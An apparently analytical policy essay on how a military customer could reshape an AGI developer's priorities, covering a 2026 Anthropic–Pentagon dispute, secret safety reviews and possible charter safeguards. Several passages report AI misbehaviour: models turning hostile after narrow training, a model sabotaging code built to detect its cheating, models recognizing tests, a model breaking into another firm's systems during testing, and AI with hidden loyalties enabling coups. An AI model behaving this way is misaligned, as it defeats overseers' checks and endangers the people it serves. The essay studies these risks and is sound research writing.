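The weight on security work can double gradually. Suppose the developer starts with 100 units of compute and equal weights on security and other work. Five requests over several years each raise the security weight by 15%, which together roughly doubles it. Other work falls from 50 units to 43, then to 36, 30, 25 and 20, though no single request reduces it by more than seven units.

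A security customer could reorder a developer's priorities through a series of requests that might each be reasonable. The Pentagon might begin by asking for a copy of the current model on a classified network, then for a few cleared engineers to maintain it. A year later it might want the next model a month early for an exercise, then fewer refusals for bomb disposal teams, and finally some reserved computing capacity in case of a crisis. A manager considering any one request alone would struggle to explain why it threatened the developer's mission. She would also compare it with last year's arrangements, which already included the earlier requests.

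The Atomic Energy Commission gave up custody of its bombs in steps, beginning with non-nuclear parts in 1950. The Defense Production Act has also expanded in steps. In testimony to the House, Levin (2025) listed a broader definition of national defense among the many changes Congress has made to the act. That definition now covers energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure as well as military production, so a developer could receive a rated order for work that has little to do with the armed forces.

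A developer can drift toward profitable commercial work just as easily. In either case, nobody may ever decide how to divide the work overall. Five managers could each be right to approve one request and still produce a division of work that none of them would have chosen.

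## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

The dispute showed that a private AI developer with many other customers can refuse the Pentagon's terms, though refusing has consequences. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August 2026 as unlawful retaliation, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The dispute concerned what the military may do with a finished model, so it is weak evidence about who controls a developer's research.

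### From contract to ultimatum

Before the dispute, Anthropic willingly supplied the military. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024 and gained access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts this history, which neither side disputed.

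Anthropic's terms for military use of Claude were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see what the military typed into Claude.

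The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses", similar to the language Hegseth required in every AI contract from January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael traded draft language by email from December to early March, and Lin found their private exchanges consistently respectful.

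Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

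### The bans

On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

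Several agencies, including the State and Treasury departments, began dropping Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It was narrower than his post, because it covered only Pentagon purchases for sensitive systems. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

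### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier has no right to forbid a lawful use of AI, because voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind him. Michael also stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack could hardly be expected to wait for that call. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

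The Pentagon also said that it could not trust Anthropic's future models. Anthropic, it argued, might build its moral views into the next version of Claude without telling anyone, and the model might then refuse a legitimate request when lives depended on it. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a live account of a July hearing, reports that the Justice Department lawyer James Harlow told Lin that officials can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do the same with a frontier model.

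The government had two incidents to support this fear. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Neither is strong evidence. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

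The fear of sabotage is reasonable, because nobody can fully inspect a large model. But as Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied, that is true of every frontier developer's models. He also argued that a saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything and then do the damage quietly, rather than make a public stand over contract terms.

### Anthropic's case

On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A developer is well placed to judge this because it has seen its model fail in testing. But the Pentagon also runs its own tests, and could reasonably say that it knows more about weapons.

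Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy many separate records about Americans and use a model to combine them into a profile of each person. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that. This argument is more open to the Pentagon's objection about authority, since Congress normally decides whether a law allows too much. But a company does not have to sell its product for every lawful purpose, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

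Anthropic's last claim was that the government had punished it for speaking publicly. The two courts disagreed most sharply on this.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress requires challenges under the newer one to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court's decision is *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

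| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense policy act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, 2–1 |

In California, Lin first asked whether the government had retaliated against protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken them anyway.

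The government's own statements weakened its case. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo justifying the designation, Michael said the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years without any recorded concern about the supply chain. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the disagreement had become public.

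Lin also found that the designation did not fit the law. She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly. Hegseth was supposed to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

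The Pentagon's reasons had changed, too. On March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. A week later, Michael wrote only about the danger of tampered updates.

Lin blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government admitted had no legal basis. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

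### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In the order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the three judges traced Hegseth's decision to Anthropic's refusal. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

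Anthropic had far more outside support than the government did. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and former service secretaries and retired officers joined briefs supporting it. The only outside brief for the government came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They thought balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, and they rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to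 fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

A model trained to refuse certain tasks could stop helping in the middle of an operation even if Anthropic had no way to switch it off. But every developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so the argument could justify excluding almost any developer.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She argued that the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

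Critics of the ruling have mostly sided with Henderson. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

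The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon did not have to treat an American company as an adversary. But the wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since they were applying the First Amendment to the same events. On that question, they seem to have differed in how far they were willing to defer to the secretary on national security.

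Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain, while other agencies can use it and military contractors can use it for unrelated work. That could change. The government had already appealed Lin's earlier, temporary injunction, and the appeals court in California paused that case to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

### The request for a rehearing

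On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court is likely to rehear the case, although such rehearings are rare. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The case was still open in mid-November, and the court had apparently not acted on the petition by early December. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain much military business, because the Pentagon has already moved most of its classified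 AI work to other suppliers.

### What the other developers accepted

Anthropic's main rivals all reached agreements with the Pentagon. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, Axios reported. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and Google followed in April. In May, the Pentagon included all three among the suppliers it named for its classified networks.

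OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes, but the company says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The limit on weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limit. According to The Information, Google's contract says that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. xAI is not known to have obtained comparable limits.

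OpenAI and Anthropic named the same two dangers, but Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses even if they were lawful, while OpenAI's written limits rely heavily on existing law. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

In one respect OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, and its own classifiers can block a request. Claude Gov had only a monitoring tool that could not intervene and whose results Anthropic could not see. If the Pentagon had mainly worried that a supplier might interfere with a model in use, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The comparison suggests that the dispute was mainly about who sets the rules, although the Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more.

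### The export controls

The export controls of June 2026 did more immediate damage to Anthropic's ordinary customers than the designation, which had mainly affected work connected with the government. Anthropic responded to the controls by switching off two models worldwide, and Constantin notes that developers in India lost access to them overnight.

The government's stated reason for the controls, Anthropic's response to a jailbroken model, was unrelated to autonomous weapons or surveillance. No public evidence shows that the government imposed them to punish Anthropic for its refusal in February. Suspicion is understandable, though, because the controls came while the lawsuits were pending, and Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, later defended them.

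The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss Mythos, and Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It would be odd to give the NSA a suspected saboteur's model, even though a government can distrust a supplier and still need its product.

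### What refusing cost

Most of the figures for Anthropic's losses are its own forecasts. The company told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. The government did not rebut the estimate. It pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company still had its federal contracts, but Lin attributed that to her injunction.

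The designation had already done some damage. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about it. One partner, which had a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Mongan said in July that most agencies were still working with the company. Two had paused contracts, and he knew of none that had canceled one since the injunction.

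By September Anthropic was saying that the designation had cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock offering, Reuters reported. The claim may be true, but it is hard to check because the company was growing quickly and nobody can observe the contracts it would otherwise have won. The Pentagon contract itself was worth only $200 million at most over two years. Most of the claimed loss was business from other customers, who feared losing their own government work.

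Anthropic could pay for the lawsuit and withstand the wait for a ruling. It sued on March 9 and won a temporary injunction 17 days later, but it did not get a final ruling in California until late August. A developer that depended on the Pentagon might not have held out that long, and a chartered developer would also have to show that it could sue the government.

### Permitted uses and research priorities

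Harlow told Lin that the Pentagon had never asked Anthropic to make a special model. It wanted the existing product without the company's limits. Lin's detailed account of the negotiations mentions no demand that Anthropic move researchers or compute to military projects, or give up any of its safety research.

Anthropic devoted some effort to security customers. It built Claude Gov before the dispute, and in 2026 it committed what it called substantial resources to helping secure critical software, at no charge to national security customers. But cyber defense also protects civilians and fits the company's aims. A critic who calls either project redirection would have to show what other work suffered.

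The Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's limits on use, which can be a form of redirection even if no researcher changes projects. Anthropic refused, but its rivals gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted. Because they were willing to supply the same service, the Pentagon could replace Anthropic within months, and the refusal did little to limit what the military could do with AI.

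## What would military priority do to safety work and public access?

Military priority would probably leave less time for safety tests, keep more of the results secret, and delay public access to new models. It might also improve security, and a government customer can sometimes accept delays that a company with competitors could not. Secrecy and delayed releases have already happened, though not clearly because of military demand. The loss of testing time is still a prediction, since no AI developer is publicly known to have skipped a safety test to meet a military deadline.

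### Time and compute

Hegseth's 30-day deadline for getting models onto military networks starts at a model's public release. It therefore puts pressure on the later checks of how the model behaves with secret data and military software, but not directly on the tests a company runs before release. If a chartered developer never released its models to the public, its deadline would have to start earlier, perhaps at the end of training, and every safety test would then use up some of the time allowed.

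Safety teams would also compete for compute, and in the allocation model they could fall behind even while total compute grew. But people may be scarcer than chips. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI researchers made development 30 times faster, human overseers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up. Suppose a year of research takes 1,000 hours to review, about half of one person's job. If the same research took 12 days, the developer would need about 15 full-time reviewers. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up, but a customer afraid of falling behind China would want to raise it.

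Companies also rush. As of 2025, Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk of being overtaken by a domestic competitor. Private developers also don't set a high standard for careful testing. In August 2026, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety tests, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

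However, a government project might replace commercial competition with competition between countries. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. The work continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the first bomb test.

Armed forces can be very strict about safety when failures kill their own people. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy began SUBSAFE, a program that requires documented proof that a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. The Navy is not known to have lost a certified submarine since. A military customer might bring the same discipline to AI, but nobody has a test for hidden aims in a model that is as clear as checking a hull for flooding. A model that works reliably for the soldiers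 who use it can also endanger everyone else.

### Secrecy

The best evidence of how secrecy affects outside judgment comes from reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, although the secrets in that case were commercial. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

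The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

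Anthropic cut much more from METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In August, it had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

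The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy had an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In both reviews, the withheld material was less reassuring than the published material. These are only two cases from one company, and METR acknowledged that much of the withheld evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Publishing it would not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have interpreted it for themselves.

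Redaction does not always matter so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could rely on that statement because METR was free to make it. METR was also free to disclose in the November assessment that Anthropic had made cuts, and to say whether its findings depended on them. A reviewer of a classified model would probably need the government's permission to say even that much, judging by how classification ordinarily works.

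The government has also kept its own safety measures secret. On August 4, 2026, White House staff walked a group of companies through the finished framework for testing advanced models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. People briefed on the framework told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks and thresholds, together with the 30-day government preview, amount to a control on releases that companies cannot challenge in public.

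This secrecy could reduce the amount of testing. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry in the industry that companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The companies inside had other business with the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were also pitching ideas to protect their federal contracts. None of this proves that a military customer distorted the framework. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, but the White House chose to keep the rules private.

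Official evaluators have also become less open. The Commerce Department's small center for testing AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Security customers could put similar pressure on a chartered developer's evaluators, though the White House is not itself such a customer.

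Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed account of how a model helped a novice make a pathogen would be dangerous, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass. Foreign spies would also learn a lot from a full description of how a company guards its model weights. But these are better reasons to hide methods and dangerous details than to hide whether a model passed. The government could publish a model's result on a biological weapons test, and the standard for passing, without revealing how to make a weapon.

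### Model behavior

A developer can make a model refuse less without retraining it, by changing its standing instructions or loosening its classifiers. Those changes are cheap and easy to reverse. Retraining goes deeper and usually takes four steps:

1. The developer collects requests that the commercial model wrongly refuses, such as a request to summarize a captured bomb-making manual.
2. Its staff, or another model, write good answers.
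3. Engineers train a copy of the model on those answers, or reward the copy when it gives similar ones. This changes the copy's weights.
4. Testers check that the copy still refuses what it should, and that nothing else has changed.

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refused less when working with classified information. It did not publish enough about their training for outsiders to judge the side effects.

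The fourth step is hard because narrow training can change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. A later version of the study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50% in some cases.

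Two of the comparisons matter for a government model. In one, the training examples had the same flawed code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the hostility depended on the code's apparent purpose. In the other, the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the model trained on flawed code without that explanation, but it was much less likely to give hostile answers to ordinary questions.

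OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that training on bad advice in fields such as health could also cause the effect, and that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Anthropic researchers found the effect in November 2025 after letting a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. In 12% of trials, the model sabotaged code meant to detect such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its other misconduct mostly disappeared.

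None of these teams studied a military model, so applying their results to one is an inference. Training a model to answer a bomb disposal team's questions resembles the security class more than the secret sabotage, and would probably not make the model hostile in general. Training it to deceive people in an influence campaign seems riskier, especially if the examples gave no legitimate reason for the deception. The developer could reduce the risk by explaining the purpose in the training data and testing broadly afterward, but a customer with a 30-day deadline may not allow enough time for that testing.

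A separate government version also protects civilians, because the commercial model keeps its safeguards. Civilians would lose that protection if the developer saved money by training one permissive model for everyone. A military model that refuses too much also poses dangers, as the D.C. Circuit's majority stressed.

### Public access

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 120 days and the government always gets it 30 days before the public. The public still gets every model, but the government has a better one a quarter of the time. This is a modest disadvantage for most users. It is a larger one for anyone defending a computer network against an attacker who has the new model, unless the government uses the month to get the flaws it finds fixed. The delay can therefore make the public safer or less safe, depending on how the agencies use it.

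Public access to models has already been delayed, as with GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, but no public evidence shows that the government wanted the delays so that the military could use a model first. The order in which companies get access may matter more than the length of the delay. Critics quoted by Nolan warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The public would still have open models, which the framework does not restrict, although these are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

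Reserving computing capacity for the military need not deprive civilians of it every day. Since the 1950s, US airlines have promised aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in return for a share of the government's peacetime business. The aircraft carry ordinary passengers until the military calls them up, as it did in 1990, 2003 and 2021. A developer could rent out its reserved chips in the same way, to customers who accept interruption. This could suit a university that can pause a large experiment for a week, but not a hospital that needs the chips to run its emergency department. If the chips had to be kept in a classified building, nobody else could use them even when the military didn't need them.

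Restrictions on research are harder to compensate for. If the most capable models ran only on classified networks, university researchers would have to study older ones and could miss dangers that appear only in the newest. Researchers with security clearances could do some of that work, but there would be fewer of them, and they could not easily check one another's results in public. This has not happened yet, and the leading companies still sell access to very capable models.

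### Safety features for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse's study is about a single government project, the case in which all these effects would be strongest. She announces four priorities for it but describes only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard it is to align a system smarter than people, keep the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty.

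A military customer could pay for the first and has plenty of planners for the third, though they might plan for different ends. It would most likely weaken the second, because an agency that had built its war plans around a model due next year would find it very hard to support stopping.

Her seven safety features would fare differently. The last column of the table is inference.

| Feature | What it involves | Probable effect of military priority |
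|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Required reports on dangerous capabilities, urgent alerts, a channel for dissent | Faster alerts, but dissent is riskier |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt training briefly; senior staff must approve a longer halt | Weaker near a delivery date |
| Board oversight | A civilian-led board of experts that can block new models | Weaker if commanders can go around it |
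| Audit and risk monitoring | Technical auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe | More resources, less public reporting |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals and plans for crises | Stronger, with a temptation to exaggerate |
| Verification project | Ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI | Useful expertise, little enthusiasm for limits |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they speed up the work | Weaker during a race |

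The military's advantage is clearest in urgent communication. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying CRITIC, a system that sends warnings of national security threats to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a warning only helps if the recipient is willing to act on it, and a general waiting for the model might see the same alert as a reason to hurry.

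The board is the most important feature, but it would do the least to prevent redirection. At each checkpoint, a supermajority of the board would have to accept the safety case before work could continue. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave the strategic use of AI to others. The board could therefore stop an unsafe model, but it would have no say if the president gave the Air Force every safe model before hospitals got access. She has a good reason for limiting its powers, because she wants to avoid giving a few unelected experts control over foreign policy.

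Her plan for a geopolitics division has a similar gap. She would keep the division apart from the teams building AGI so that nobody could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster, but she suggests the Department of Defense could house it. If the Pentagon were also the developer's main customer, it would have much the same motive to exaggerate. It would be safer to put the division in the State Department or to have another agency check its estimates.

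### Concentration of power

A small group that tries to seize a country normally needs many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hard-liners ordered an assault on the Russian parliament building, but officers refused to carry it out and the coup collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They worry about AI systems loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and leaders with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

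Military priority could make the first and third of these more likely. Armies value obedience, and a military project would try to build a system that reliably followed its commanders. Secrecy would let few people see what orders it received. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal coup among the crises the project should prepare for and says that stopping one might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Neither would help much if the plotters were commanders and the armed forces already depended on the system.

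A developer could train an otherwise obedient model to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers have a duty to do. This would conflict with the Pentagon's wish for a model that seldom refuses, but only in cases where the Pentagon should not want compliance. The harder problem is that a model may be unable to determine whether an order is lawful, particularly if the people giving the order control all the information the model receives.

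Supporters of a state project reply that private control carries a similar danger. The head of an AI company could keep the best model for internal use or have engineers give it a hidden loyalty, without facing the elections and inspectors general that constrain a government. A single project would also reduce the number of groups that could recklessly build a dangerous system. Hastings-Woodhouse, whose study mostly leaves this subject out, agrees that power over frontier models is already concentrated in a handful of companies.

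The reply is right about companies, but a government already has an army, police and the power to punish people who disobey. Exclusive control of the best AI would remove one of the few reasons it still depends on outsiders. Competition among several companies provides some protection, because a government or an executive planning a coup would have to worry about the other companies' models. The protection is weaker if every company has agreed to the same military terms. Nobody is known to have attempted a coup with advanced AI, so the size of the danger is a matter of judgment. It probably depends less on who owns the developer than on how many independent people must agree before the developer's most powerful system can act.

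## Which charter provisions could limit the pressure?

No charter could stop a president and a Congress that both wanted the developer to work mainly for the military, because together they could rewrite it. A good charter could still make them redirect the developer slowly and in public. The most useful provisions are probably a reserve of compute for safety work and emergency powers that end unless Congress renews them. Limits on dismissing directors, the traditional way to make a federal body independent, have offered much less protection since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026.

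### Ranked purposes

If a charter ranks its purposes, managers know which to favor when two conflict. Congress ranked defense first for the Atomic Energy Commission, and it could rank safety first for an AGI developer, as it did for the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency once had to promote airlines as well as regulate them. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress dropped the duty to promote and made safety the highest priority. The agency still left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

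A charter that gives several purposes equal weight leaves managers more discretion. The Federal Reserve must pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and its officials decide how to balance them. A similar charter would protect an AI developer's civilian work only as long as its managers wanted it to.

A government could get around either kind of charter by relabeling the work, since a tool for defending networks can count as safety, defense or public benefit. A narrower rule would be harder to evade. For instance, Congress could require the developer to complete required safety tests before delivery, even if that means missing the delivery date, and an inspector could check whether it had done so.

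### A separate military organization

Congress can also give the military work to another agency. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 put American space activities under a civilian agency, NASA, except for those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or defense, which went to the Pentagon. The president settled doubtful cases, and either NASA's administrator or the secretary of defense could take a dispute to him, whereas the atomic energy law had given only the military that right.

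The division protected NASA. In 1960 the Army had to hand over Wernher von Braun's rocket team to NASA, which ran the moon landings as an open, civilian program. The protection was weaker when NASA needed the Air Force's support, as it did for the Shuttle.

Separating NASA from the military also led to competing programs. The Air Force worked on its own piloted spacecraft until 1963 and then on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small station for photographing the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration canceled the laboratory in 1969, after the Air Force had spent more than $1 billion on it without launching a crew. Since the early 1980s the Pentagon has usually spent more on space than NASA has. The 1958 law kept NASA civilian but did not limit the country's military work in space.

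Two AGI programs would be more worrying than two space programs. They would compete for the same scarce researchers and chips, and whichever was behind might skip safety tests to catch up. They would also be harder to separate, because one model can serve both a general and a hospital, while a spy satellite and a weather satellite are different machines. A president could therefore plausibly call any large training run a defense activity.

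As a compromise, the charter could have the civilian developer train general models and a separate military body, with its own staff and computers, adapt copies of them. The Pentagon would still have reason to press for changes to the original models, but its requests would have to go from one organization to the other and would probably leave a record.

### Reserves and caps

OpenAI has already tried reserving compute for safety. In July 2023 it promised a team working on aligning superintelligent AI 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI had not published a schedule for delivering the compute, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

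A reserve is stronger if it is written into a statute. Since 1982 Congress has required federal agencies with large research budgets to spend a minimum share of their outside research money on small companies, and it has raised that share from 0.2% to 3.2%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2013 that several had missed the minimum in some years, but the rule has lasted for decades and directed billions of dollars to small companies.

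An AI developer's charter should reserve a percentage of compute for safety research, because a fixed amount would stop mattering as total compute grows. The reserve should also include machines good enough for large experiments, or managers could meet the requirement with old chips. A determined government would probably leave the percentage alone and change the definition of safety research, perhaps to include tests of whether a targeting system hits its targets.

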